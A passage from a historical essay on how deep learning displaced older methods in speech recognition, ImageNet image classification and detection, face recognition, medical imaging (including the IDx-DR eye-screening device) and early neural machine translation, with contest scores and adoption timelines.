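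End-to-end recognisers also gave up an advantage of the old design, whose separate language model could learn from far more text than was available as transcribed speech. But they were simpler and smaller, which mattered most when recognition ran on the phone itself. In March 2019 Google moved dictation in its Gboard keyboard on Pixel phones to a single end-to-end network that ran without a server. That was more than four years after Baidu's Deep Speech had done without a hidden Markov model, and nearly seven years after Android's first deep networks. Hybrids stayed in use elsewhere into the 2020s. Replacing the whole GMM-HMM therefore took most of a decade, although replacing the GMM alone had taken about a year from decisive result to product.

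By 2025 the most accurate open recognisers combined an encoder called a Conformer with a large language model. The Conformer uses convolution and attention, a mechanism for weighing every part of the input against every other, to turn the sound into a compact representation, from which the language model generates the text. Where speed matters more, as in live captions, developers still use CTC and a related design called the transducer, which can produce words while the person is speaking.

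## The ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2014

Speech groups could put a neural network into an existing recogniser and keep the parts around it, but in image recognition the network replaced nearly the whole system. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was a single trained model that took in pixels and produced labels, so groups that followed it had to set aside years of their own work. Even so, the number of teams using a convolutional network in the contest's classification task rose from one of six in 2012 to 16 of 18 in 2013.

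### The task and the scores

The organisers gave every team about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and scored the teams' programs on a separate set, which had 100,000 photographs in the later years. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The rules allowed five guesses because a photograph may show several things but has only one label, and a program should not lose marks for naming something that is really there (ImageNet, 2014).

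*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, compares it with PASCAL VOC, the annual contest on which they modelled it. In 2010 PASCAL had 20 categories and 19,737 images, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images. The organisers replaced 321 of ImageNet's categories in 2011 and 90 in 2012, then made no further changes to the data. Scores from 2012 to 2014 are therefore directly comparable, and the earlier ones roughly so.

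The last column of the table below comes from counting the teams' own descriptions of their methods, mostly in the results ImageNet posted after each contest.

| Year | Winner of the classification task | Winning top-5 error | Best entry without a network | Teams using a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2% | 28.2% | 0 of 11 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 25.8% | 0 of 4 |
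| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra images | 26.2% | 1 of 6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7%, or 11.2% with extra images | 22.4% | 16 of 18 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 99.5% | 24 of 25 |

### The pipeline that AlexNet beat

By 2010 most work on image classification combined a hand-designed feature extractor with a simple classifier in the same way. A program described many small patches of a picture and summarised the descriptions in one long list of numbers for the classifier. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry is a good example, because the team described it as a conventional pipeline and gave its dimensions.

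The first step used SIFT, a descriptor that the computer scientist David Lowe had designed years earlier. SIFT divides a patch into a grid of 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. These 128 numbers change little when the lighting changes or the object shifts slightly. Oxford's program computed SIFT descriptors and a second descriptor for colour at several scales, using closely spaced patches in a regular grid. It also added each patch's position in the picture.

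A picture yields thousands of patches, and a classifier needs one list of fixed length. Earlier systems sorted the patches into clusters and counted how many fell into each, an approach that a lecture from Inria (2014), the French computer science institute, sets out step by step. The Fisher vector keeps more information. The program first fits a mixture of Gaussian curves to patches from many pictures, using the same kind of model that speech recognisers used to score slices of audio. Then, for each curve k with centre μₖ, spread σₖ and weight wₖ, it works out how the patches of one particular picture differ from that curve:

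Gₖ = 1/(N√wₖ) · Σᵢ γᵢₖ (xᵢ − μₖ)/σₖ

Here xᵢ is the descriptor of patch i, N is the number of patches, and γᵢₖ is the probability that patch i came from curve k. If the picture's patches look like those of an average picture, Gₖ is close to zero. A second set of sums does the same for the curves' spreads. Oxford used 1,024 curves and about 66 numbers per patch. That gives 2 × 1,024 × 66, or about 135,000, numbers for SIFT and the same number for colour.

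In the last step, a linear support vector machine for each category scored the picture by a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. The program then output the five categories with the highest scores.

Using more numbers to describe each picture gave better results. In 2012 a joint team from Xerox and Inria entered one system with 64,000 numbers per picture, which had an error of 33.4%, and another with a million, which had an error of 27.1%. A million four-byte numbers for each of 1.2 million pictures would fill nearly five terabytes, so the team had to compress them heavily. The older method could therefore benefit from more computing power too, but here about sixteen times as many numbers lowered the error by about six points.

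It also learned in separate stages. The program fitted the Gaussian curves without using the labels, and SIFT stayed fixed. If the descriptors missed a detail that distinguished two breeds of dog, the final classifier could not correct them.

### What AlexNet did differently

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the contest under the name SuperVision. Their network takes a 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels across, which move over the image four pixels at a time. Four more convolutional layers follow, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, and after them three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The network turns the last layer's outputs into probabilities for the 1,000 categories.

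Most of the network's 60 million weights are in the first fully connected layer, and no convolutional layer has more than 1% of them. Even so, removing any of the middle convolutional layers raised the error on the first guess by about two points, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

Some of AlexNet's design choices made training fast enough to be practical. Earlier networks usually passed each unit's total input through an S-shaped function such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the function's slope, so the weights barely change where the function is flat. AlexNet used rectified units, whose function, max(0, x), has a slope of one for every positive input. On a smaller dataset, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than the same network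 with tanh.

Other techniques dealt with overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorise its training examples. Each label, chosen from 1,000, carries about ten bits of information, so 1.2 million labels give about 12 million bits for setting the network's 60 million weights. The team cut random 224-pixel squares out of 256-pixel pictures and flipped some of them, which multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, although many were near-copies. They also altered the colours slightly, which cut the error rate by more than one percentage point.

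The first two fully connected layers used dropout, a technique that Hinton's group had only just introduced. For each training example, the program sets each unit's output to zero with probability one half. Because a unit cannot rely on any particular other unit being active, it has to learn something useful in many combinations. In the contest itself, all the units were active, with their outputs halved. Dropout doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

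The network was too large for one Nvidia GTX 580 graphics card, which had only three gigabytes of memory. Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. This lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points compared with a network of half the width on a single card. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the pictures. The team wrote that the network's size was limited by memory and by how long they were willing to train, and that faster cards and more data would be enough to improve the results. They had already filled the memory of two consumer cards, which suggests that a single student's project had little unused computing power available.

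Krizhevsky's team left out the layer-by-layer pretraining that speech groups had thought essential, although the team expected it to help. They also published their GPU code, cuda-convnet, so other groups did not have to write their own.

### Why this result was decisive

The usual comparison of AlexNet's 15.3% error rate with the 26.2% of the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, slightly overstates AlexNet's lead. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images, while the Tokyo team used only the contest's images. With only those images, AlexNet's error rate was 16.4% for an average of five networks and 18.2% for a single network, which was still eight points lower than Tokyo's.

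An eight-point gap was too large to attribute to tuning. Tokyo, Oxford and the Xerox team finished within one point of each other, with error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. Tokyo's four entries, which combined its classifiers in different ways, differed by less than a point. The Xerox team reported that better training methods had gained it about two points since the previous year. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated how much scores would vary with a different sample of test pictures, and AlexNet's 99.9% confidence interval was 16.0% to 16.8%. According to ImageNet, AlexNet also beat Tokyo in nearly every category, so its lead did not come from a few kinds of object.

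The older method had also almost stopped improving on this test. Its best error was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, though the categories changed, which makes these figures harder to compare. The Toronto team avoided that problem by running AlexNet on the 2010 test, where its error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published result, which used Fisher vectors.

Convolutional networks had already led a smaller contest, on German traffic signs. They took the leading places in its first stage, in January 2011, with about 99% correct, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. The entries came from Cireşan's team at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA and from Pierre Sermanet, who later worked with Yann LeCun at New York University on an ImageNet entry. January 2011 is a reasonable date for deep learning's first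 competitive result in image recognition, 21 months before AlexNet's win. But traffic signs are flat and rigid and come in few kinds, and the contest was part of a neural network conference, whose audience was already the most receptive to the method.

### The resistance, and who gave it up

In the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that most vision researchers had believed a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task, and had assumed a network would never learn to classify natural photographs from examples alone. This is the winners' description of their opponents, but the contest's record supports it, since none of the 15 teams in the first two years entered a deep network. One team in 2010 used a neural network to shorten its list of hand-designed measurements before another method classified the images, and ImageNet lists that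 team last.

The sceptics were right about the small datasets they knew. Caltech 101, a standard test of the previous decade, usually had 15 to 30 training pictures for each category, and a network with 60 million weights would have memorised them. The Toronto team credited Fei-Fei Li's group with building a collection large enough "to show what neural networks could really do."

The programme for the contest's October 2012 workshop listed talks by the Oxford and Tokyo teams, then Toronto's, then half an hour of discussion (ImageNet, 2012). The losing groups' later entries show how each responded.

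| Group | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Fisher vectors, 26.2% | Fisher vectors, 24.4% | Fisher vectors and a network, 18.3% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors, 27.0% | Fisher vectors and a network, 15.2% | Networks only, 7.3% |
| Xerox and Inria | Fisher vectors, 27.1% | No entry | No entry |
| Amsterdam | Fisher vectors, 29.6% | Networks, 14.3% | Networks, 12.1% |

The Amsterdam team switched to deep learning for classification within a year. The Oxford team took two years to drop the older methods entirely, and the Tokyo team was still combining the two approaches in 2014. Oxford came second in classification that year and won the task of locating the main object in each picture.

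Newcomers made up most of the increase in teams using neural networks, from one in six in 2012 to 16 in 18 in 2013. Of the 16, only Oxford, Amsterdam and IBM had entered the classification task in earlier years. Some of the other 13 shared members, such as Matthew Zeiler, who belonged to both Clarifai, the start-up that won, and a New York University team. If teams with shared members are merged, 12 of 14 entries used networks, so networks still became the majority method for image classification at the contest of late 2013, about a year after the decisive result.

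Vision conferences moved more slowly. In June 2013, the main one gave its best paper prize to a paper on a faster way of running deformable part models, an older technique for finding objects. Submissions had been due the previous autumn, within weeks of AlexNet's win.

### Copying the winner

Many of the 2013 teams could change method in one year because they built on existing designs and code, as their descriptions in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* show. A group at Adobe started from the Toronto paper and widened the network. A team from the National University of Singapore thanked Krizhevsky for sharing the core code. A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security built its entry on cuda-convnet. Researchers at Microsoft had written their own training software, which they reported ran 30 to 40% faster than cuda-convnet, but they took AlexNet as their baseline.

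A group at Berkeley reproduced AlexNet almost exactly and got an error of 19.2% from a single network. This was one point higher than the error of Toronto's own single network, a difference the group attributed to leaving out the colour changes in training. Berkeley entered to publicise DeCAF, its free implementation, rather than to win. The group had already made DeCAF public and was about to release the trained weights, which would let other laboratories use a network that had already learned from 1.2 million pictures, without training it themselves.

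The equipment was modest as well. The Chinese ministry's institute trained on one graphics card for two days, a team from Beijing and the French telephone company Orange for a week, and IBM and Clarifai for ten days. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, finished with 13.6% error, ahead of Adobe, Microsoft and IBM.

Copying did not guarantee a good result. Three of the 16 network teams had errors between 25.2% and 26.2%, worse than Tokyo's Fisher vectors. A Russian team replaced the last layer of its network with a different classifier and had an error of 99.5%, the same as guessing. The older methods were still improving when most teams stopped relying on them. Singapore's entry without a network had an error of 22.4%, nearly four points lower than the best such entry of 2012.

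Several teams kept their old system and averaged its answers with the network's. Three of them also submitted the parts separately, which shows how much the old method still added.

| Team, 2013 | Older method alone | Networks alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 22.4% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| Oxford | 23.1% | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| IBM | 66.3% | 20.8% | 20.7% |

Oxford gained most from averaging, perhaps because it had rebuilt its Fisher vectors in two layers and had only one network to combine them with. By 2014 a Singapore team's networks reached 10.3% error on their own, and adding traditional features and a further correction step reduced this only to 9.8%. Averaging let a group use the new method without admitting that the old one had lost, and it helped as long as the two made different mistakes.

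By 2014 the software had spread further. Yangqing Jia, who wrote DeCAF, had followed it with Caffe, a faster toolkit, and entries from Oxford, Brno, Queensland and a Korean university used it. The contest's rules mentioned networks already trained with Caffe as something teams would ordinarily bring, and Nvidia offered to let entrants use its graphics cards. According to the descriptions ImageNet published, 35 of the 36 teams, counting those that entered only object detection, used convolutional networks. The exception, from the University of Isfahan in Iran, used SIFT and scored no better than chance.

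The leaders in 2014 won by making networks deeper. Oxford stacked small filters, three pixels across, in networks of up to 19 layers. GoogLeNet added layers that shrink the data before it reaches the filters that need the most computation, which allowed a deeper and wider network with fewer weights in total. Google Research's *Building a deeper understanding of images* describes the entry as open, with methods available to everyone, and explains the name as a tribute to LeCun's LeNet. The computing needed for a competitive entry grew quickly. AlexNet had trained on two graphics cards in less than a week, but Oxford needed four newer cards for two to three weeks to train each network.

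### Object detection took a year longer

In 2013 the organisers added a harder task. A program had to find every object from 200 categories in a picture and draw a box around each one. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area that the two cover together, with some allowance for very small objects. Programs attach a confidence score to each box, and the organisers can set a threshold anywhere along that scale. Two quantities then matter:

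precision = correct boxes / all boxes drawn

recall = correct boxes / all objects present

A strict threshold gives high precision and low recall, and a loose one gives low precision and high recall. Average precision summarises the results across all thresholds for one category. A team's score is the mean of its average precision over the 200 categories, called mean average precision, and a higher score is better.

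The Amsterdam team, which had switched to networks for classification, won detection that year with SIFT. Its program used selective search, which groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions likely to contain an object, and described each region with densely sampled colour SIFT descriptors. This scored 19.2%. The team then trained a convolutional network to estimate which objects a picture contained and used the estimates to adjust each region's scores, which raised the result to 22.6%. Without the network, Amsterdam would have finished slightly behind the Japanese company NEC, which got 19.6% from hand-designed features.

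Teams that relied on networks for detection mostly did badly. New York University reached 19.4%, but only by training first on the classification pictures, which counted as outside data. A Toronto group that included Ruslan Salakhutdinov slid a network across the image and got 11.5%. A University of Illinois team got 1.0% with a deliberately simple method that cut each picture into 128 squares and classified each one with a network trained on the 2012 contest data.

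The method that changed this came from Berkeley in November 2013, so close to the contest that the DeCAF team's description already linked to the paper. Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik called it R-CNN, for regions with convolutional network features. It works in these steps:

1. Selective search proposes about 2,000 regions in the picture.
2. The program resizes each region and feeds it to a network like AlexNet. Researchers have trained this network on the 1.2 million classification pictures, replaced its last layer, and trained it further on regions from the detection pictures.
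3. The network's last hidden layer gives 4,096 numbers for each region.
4. A linear support vector machine for each category scores the region from those numbers.
5. Where several boxes overlap on the same object, the program keeps the one with the highest score. A final regression step shifts the edges of the box to fit better.

R-CNN resembles the speech hybrid more than it resembles AlexNet. It kept the old pipeline's region proposals and support vector machines, and used the network only to describe each region, replacing SIFT. It scored 31.4% on the 2013 test pictures, almost nine points above that year's winner.

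In August 2014 Google won with 43.9%, and all 17 detection teams used networks, most of them in variants of R-CNN. Google's score cannot be compared directly with the 22.6% of 2013, because the organisers had added about 60,000 fully annotated pictures and Google had also trained on the classification set. Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Amsterdam's 2013 system rose from 22.6% to 26.3% when trained on the 2014 data. Amsterdam's new network-based system scored 32.0% with the same data and 35.4% with the classification pictures added. The change of method therefore raised the score more than either addition of data.

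They probably overestimate the effect of data on R-CNN's rise from 31.4% to 34.5% between the two years. They attribute the rise to the larger training set, but the Berkeley team had also enlarged its network. In the team's control experiments, on a separate set of pictures, the new data added 1.5 points and the larger network another 0.9.

Part of the delay in detection arose because a classification network gives one answer for a whole picture and learns to ignore where the object is. Researchers needed a computationally efficient way to choose which parts of a picture to give the network, and the best one available came from the older tradition. Labels were also scarcer. The 2013 detection training set had about 346,000 boxed objects, against 1.2 million labelled pictures for classification, and the Toronto group, which trained on that set alone, got half the winner's score. But the Singapore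 team reached 37.2% in 2014 without the classification pictures, so scarce data can't have been the whole obstacle.

R-CNN was also slow because it ran its network once for every region, or about 2,000 times per picture. Microsoft's 2014 entry ran the convolutional layers once over the whole picture and shared the result among the regions, which made it tens of times faster. Amsterdam still submitted a Fisher vector system that year alongside its two network entries, and said its advantage was speed.

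Once Berkeley had released the code, using the method took little expertise. Akrit Mohapatra, an undergraduate at Virginia Tech, ran it as a summer project with a colleague, changed some settings, and scored 30.3%. That was well above the previous year's winning score, and four points above what that winner's system achieved with the same enlarged detection set.

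## Photo search, face recognition and medical images

Seven months after the 2012 ImageNet contest, Google was using a network modelled on AlexNet in a public product. American regulators did not authorise a program that could detect a disease in an image without a doctor's help until April 2018, five and a half years after the contest, and few clinics used it even then. Both programs relied on deep learning, so the difference in timing was mostly due to their other requirements.

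### Photo search

Hinton and his students Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, DNNresearch, in 2012. Google bought it in March 2013, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). The students moved to Google, and Hinton split his working time between Google and the university.

Google already had a use for AlexNet in searching personal photos. A search engine can find pictures on the web from their file names and the text around them, but a personal photo usually comes with little besides its pixels. Rosenberg (2013) explains in *Improving Photo Search*, a post on Google's research site, that the image search team built models similar to AlexNet after seeing the contest results. On the team's own test pictures, these models had double the average precision of the other approaches it had tried. Google then acquired the rights to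 the technology and adapted it to run on billions of images.

Google (2013) announced on 23 May that people could now search their own photos by what was in them. Rosenberg puts the time from academic laboratory to launch at "just a little over six months". The purchase had been public for only ten weeks, so the team must have started well before it. This first deployment came about seven months after the decisive result in the October contest, compared with ten to twelve months in speech recognition.

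Google trained the network on about ten million images from the web instead of the contest's pictures. The team collected 5,000 images for each of about 2,000 categories, chosen from the most popular labels on Google's social network, Google+. Web pictures of flowers are often close-ups of a single bloom, but the network also handled family photos well, where a flower may be one of many things in view. It also learned categories such as "dance", "kiss" and "meal", for which an engineer would struggle to write a feature extractor because no particular colour, texture or shape defines them.

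For the launch, the team kept only the 1,100 categories that the network recognised most precisely. It could drop the others because a search tool is useful even if it misses many things. The remaining mistakes did little harm. Rosenberg mentions a banana slug mistaken for a snake and a donkey mistaken for a dog. Google also owned the computers and had the users, and no outside body had to approve the error rate.

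### DeepFace

Facebook had millions of photos labeled with people's names, which few face recognition researchers could get. The usual test was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,323 web photos of 5,749 celebrities. A program must decide whether each of 6,000 pairs of photos shows the same person. The best earlier systems used tens of thousands of hand-designed measurements per face.

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) kept one step of the older approach, straightening the face first. The program finds six points around the eyes, nose and mouth and uses them to rotate and scale the picture. It then finds 67 more points, matches them to an average three-dimensional head, and warps the picture until the face looks straight ahead.

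The straightened face goes into DeepFace's nine-layer network, which has more than 120 million weights. Straightening puts the eyes in about the same place in every picture, so three of the layers learn separate filters for each position instead of sharing them across the picture as a convolutional layer does. This takes many more weights, and the team could train them only because it had 4.4 million labelled photos of 4,030 Facebook users. Training the network to name these people took three days. To compare two new faces, the program measures how similar their outputs are at the layer just before the one that names people.

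| Method | Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|
| Network without any straightening | 87.9% |
| Straightened faces, simple hand-designed features, no network | 91.4% |
| Network with two-dimensional straightening only | 94.3% |
| Best earlier system | 96.33% |
| One network with full straightening and a classifier trained on the test's practice pairs | 97.00% |
| Several networks combined | 97.35% |
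| People looking at cropped faces | 97.53% |

The combined networks made 27% fewer errors than the best earlier system and came within 0.2 points of the human score, a gap smaller than the result's standard error of 0.25 points. But the human score is for faces cropped from their surroundings. Professionals also took most of the test photos, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the networks handle blurred snapshots.

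Without the straightening step, DeepFace's network did worse than simple features on straightened faces. Training on only a tenth of Facebook's photos raised the error in naming Facebook users from 8.7% to 20.7%. The best earlier system had learned from about 100,000 photos, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of DeepFace's lead came from its network and how much from training on 44 times as many photos.

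Taigman and colleagues describe a research system, so their paper gives a date for the decisive result in face recognition but not for deployment. Speed would not have been an obstacle, since the whole process took a third of a second per photo on one core of an ordinary processor.

### Medical images in the laboratory

Researchers had tried convolutional networks on medical images as early as 1995, and in 2012 Cireşan's team, which had done well on traffic signs, used them to trace the membranes of nerve cells in microscope pictures. But most of the field adopted deep learning later. In *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Litjens, Kooi and colleagues (2017) found 308 papers that applied deep learning to medical images, 242 of which appeared in 2016 or January 2017. The number of papers had begun to climb quickly in 2015.

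The survey counted only papers on deep learning, so it doesn't show what share of the field's research used the method. Its authors, who work in medical imaging, judged that deep learning already dominated the major conferences. Medical imaging contests suggest a similar date. In 2015, 192 teams competed for $200,000 to measure the volume of the heart from scans, and the leading teams all used deep learning. In two long-running contests for outlining the liver and the prostate, older methods led until 2016. Deep learning therefore probably became the majority method in medical imaging research in 2016, about three years after it did in the ImageNet contest.

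Part of the delay was technical. Researchers could download a network trained on ImageNet and apply it to an X-ray, and many of the first papers did this. However, many medical scans are three-dimensional and grey, and no ready-made network existed for them. Doctors also often need the outline of an organ or a tumour, whereas AlexNet produced one label for a whole picture. U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues introduced in 2015, shrinks the image to identify what is in it, then enlarges the result until every pixel has a label. Direct connections between the two halves of the network restore the fine detail lost in shrinking.

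Labels for medical scans were harder to get than the scans themselves. Litjens and colleagues note that most Western hospitals had stored their scans digitally for at least a decade and had millions of them. But radiologists had recorded their findings as free text, which a training program cannot use directly. ImageNet's creators hired online workers to label dogs and cars, but judging a shadow on a lung scan takes a specialist, and even specialists disagree. When four radiologists marked nodules in one widely used set of lung scans, they disagreed about three times as many nodules as they all accepted.

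Companies that already had labelled images could switch quickly. Litjens and colleagues describe a 2016 conference talk by a researcher at a leading maker of mammogram-reading software. In a few weeks of experiments on a private database, AlexNet had beaten the features the company's engineers had spent years designing. Academic groups working on the same problem had to use old scanned films because no large public collection of digital mammograms existed.

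Diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina, suited deep learning better than most diseases. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. These are flat colour pictures, like ImageNet's, so a network already trained on ImageNet was a good starting point. At the end of 2016, a Google team led by Varun Gulshan published a landmark study in the medical journal JAMA. The team trained a later version of GoogLeNet on about 128,000 retinal photographs, each graded by three to seven doctors from a panel of 54.

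The researchers tested the network on two other sets, of about 10,000 and 1,700 photographs. At the setting intended for screening, its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it detected, was 97.5% on the larger set and 96.1% on the smaller. Its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it correctly cleared, was 93.4% and 93.9%. These results were strong evidence that the network could detect the disease in stored photographs, but the tests did not show whether nurses in a busy clinic could take usable photographs or whether patients would be better off.

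### IDx-DR and the wait for routine use

The small company IDx developed IDx-DR, a system that analyses photographs from one particular model of retinal camera and reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff of the University of Iowa designed it, and in 2016 he published a paper on improving automated detection of retinopathy by adding deep learning. According to Healio's *FDA allows marketing of IDx-DR artificial intelligence device for diabetic retinopathy detection* (2018), IDx-DR was the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the results.

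IDx first had to test the device on patients. The trial took place in primary care offices, where it would be used, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA’s first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018). It involved 900 patients, and Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, a system with these figures would catch about 174 of them and wrongly refer about 74 of the other 800. The scores are lower than Google's, but the two studies used different patients and different standards for a correct answer, so the scores don't show which system is better.

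The next table measures each step from AlexNet's win in October 2012.

| Step | Date | Time since AlexNet's win |
|---|---|---|
| Google launches photo search | May 2013 | 7 months |
| Most of the surveyed medical papers appear | 2016 | 3 to 4 years |
| Google publishes its retinopathy study | End of 2016 | 4 years |
| The FDA authorises IDx-DR | April 2018 | 5½ years |
| IDx-DR's trial results appear in a journal | August 2018 | Nearly 6 years |
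| A US billing code for automated eye screening takes effect | January 2021 | 8 years |
| Automated readings make up 2.2% of diabetic eye imaging | 2021 to 2023 | 8 to 11 years |

American clinics bill insurers by numbered codes, and without a suitable code a clinic may have no reliable way to charge for a service. IDx-DR was authorised almost three years before it had a code, 92229, which Sylvia (2024) dates to January 2021 in *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*.

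The billing code also lets researchers count how often clinics use these systems. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that clinics billed it 3,440 times between 2021 and 2023, out of 154,136 visits for diabetic eye imaging. That is about 0.09% of adults with diabetes, which implies a total of fewer than four million, so the percentage evidently covers only those in the study's records. The count would miss clinics that paid for screening in other ways, so it probably understates use. The maker has reported installing IDx-DR in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but some of those clinics may not be using it.

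Low payment is one likely reason. In 2023 a clinic earned $40.28 on average for an automated reading, more than the $29.14 for a reading by a physician. But the clinic also had to buy a camera and connect the software to its patient records, and a practice that screened only a few patients a week would take a long time to recover the cost. According to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, rejected the values that the American Medical Association's committee had recommended, and its contractors set lower rates.

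Eye screening was also reaching few patients by any method. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had eye imaging. Software that reads eye photographs accurately cannot help patients who never have one taken. Some clinics now use automated screening in ordinary care. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 diabetic patients at Johns Hopkins primary care sites and found that at-risk patients were more likely to see an eye specialist when the clinic used the automated system, though differences between the patient groups could explain part of this.

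Medical AI has spread much further, judged by authorisations alone. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 FDA authorisations by the end of 2025, of which 42 dated from before 2016 and 331 came in 2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reported that the total had passed 1,600 by September 2026. The list goes back to 1995 and counts updated versions of a device separately, so it includes devices that don't use deep learning and counts some products more than once.

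About 96% of these devices went through a faster process for products similar to ones already on the market, a route not open to IDx-DR because it had no such predecessor. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by early December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Trials and regulators therefore help explain why the first autonomous system did not arrive until 2018, but they explain much less of the low use since then. For eye screening, the remaining obstacles were payment, equipment and the small number of patients who had their eyes photographed.

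## Machine translation research, 2013 to 2017

Translation researchers, unlike the makers of medical software, did not have to wait for labeled data or regulators. Parliaments and international bodies had published hundreds of millions of words with their translations, and an annual contest compared systems on the same news stories. Translation researchers still switched to neural networks about four years after entrants in the ImageNet contest did, mainly because no network could translate whole sentences well until 2014. Entrants in the translation contest switched over the next two years.

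### How phrase-based translation worked

A phrase-based system learned from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). A program worked out which words corresponded, collected short word sequences with their translations, and recorded how often each pairing occurred in a phrase table. A separate language model, like the one in a speech recogniser, learned only from text in the target language.

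Take the German sentence "Er hat das Haus gesehen", which is word for word "he has the house seen". Suppose the phrase table gives "he has" for "er hat" with probability 0.6, "the house" for "das Haus" with 0.8, and "seen" for "gesehen" with 0.7. Multiplied together these make 0.336, whatever order the English phrases come in. The system has to choose the order, and it does so by adding up weighted scores:

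score(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ · hⱼ(x)

Here x is a candidate translation, each hⱼ is the score from one component, and λⱼ is the weight of that component. With invented but plausible numbers, and probabilities turned into logarithms so that they can be added, two candidates compare like this:

| Component | Weight | "he has the house seen" | "he has seen the house" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase table | 1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
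| Language model | 0.5 | −21 | −14 |
| Words jumped over in the German | −0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total score | | −11.6 | −9.6 |

The second candidate wins because the language model gives normal English a higher score, which outweighs the penalty for jumping ahead to "gesehen" and back. If the penalty's weight were −1 instead of −0.3, the second candidate would score −13.1 and lose. Engineers therefore tuned the weights on sample sentences until better translations tended to score higher.

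The phrase-based design had limits that tuning could not remove. The system stored phrases as strings of letters, so what it learned about "house" did not help it with "houses". Its language model usually looked back only four words. Koehn (2017) points out in *Neural Machine Translation* that a weighted sum also cannot express a rule such as "trust the language model less in short sentences". Philipp Koehn, then at Johns Hopkins University, had helped to invent the phrase-based method and run the annual contest.

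### Networks as one more component

Koehn describes two single-network translation models from 1997 as strikingly similar to those that later became dominant. The computers of the time could train them only on toy examples, and researchers dropped the approach for almost two decades.

Neural networks returned to machine translation as parts of phrase-based systems. In 2007 Holger Schwenk showed large gains in public evaluations from a neural language model, but few groups followed quickly because it took heavy computation and many lacked GPUs or the skill to use them. In 2014 Jacob Devlin and colleagues improved a very strong phrase-based system with a network that used both the source sentence and the translation so far. Stahlberg (2019) notes in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* that all these approaches kept the weighted sum and only exchanged or added parts. The network mostly supplied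 one more feature hⱼ in that sum, whereas in the speech hybrid it had taken over the central job of scoring sounds.

### The encoder-decoder and attention

Neural machine translation uses one network for the whole job. It gives the probability of a translation y of a sentence x one word at a time:

P(y | x) = Πⱼ P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x)

An encoder-decoder model computes the probability of a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the source sentence and the words already written. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the source sentence word by word and updates a list of numbers. The decoder, a second recurrent network, starts from the final list and produces one word at a time, taking each word as its next input, until it produces an end marker. Training adjusts both networks together with backpropagation.

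Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom published the first of this family of neural translation models in 2013. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, and colleagues at Google built one of the first such systems to work without help from a phrase-based system. Stahlberg credits much of its impact to its simplicity, since older systems used very many hand-engineered features. It translated better when it read the source sentence backwards, probably because this put the first words of the source sentence close to the first words of the translation.

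These models translated short sentences reasonably well but long ones badly. The encoder had to represent every sentence, whether five words or fifty, as a list of numbers of the same length. One group tried splitting long sentences into clauses and translating each separately, but then a word could not move from one clause to another, as German verbs often must.

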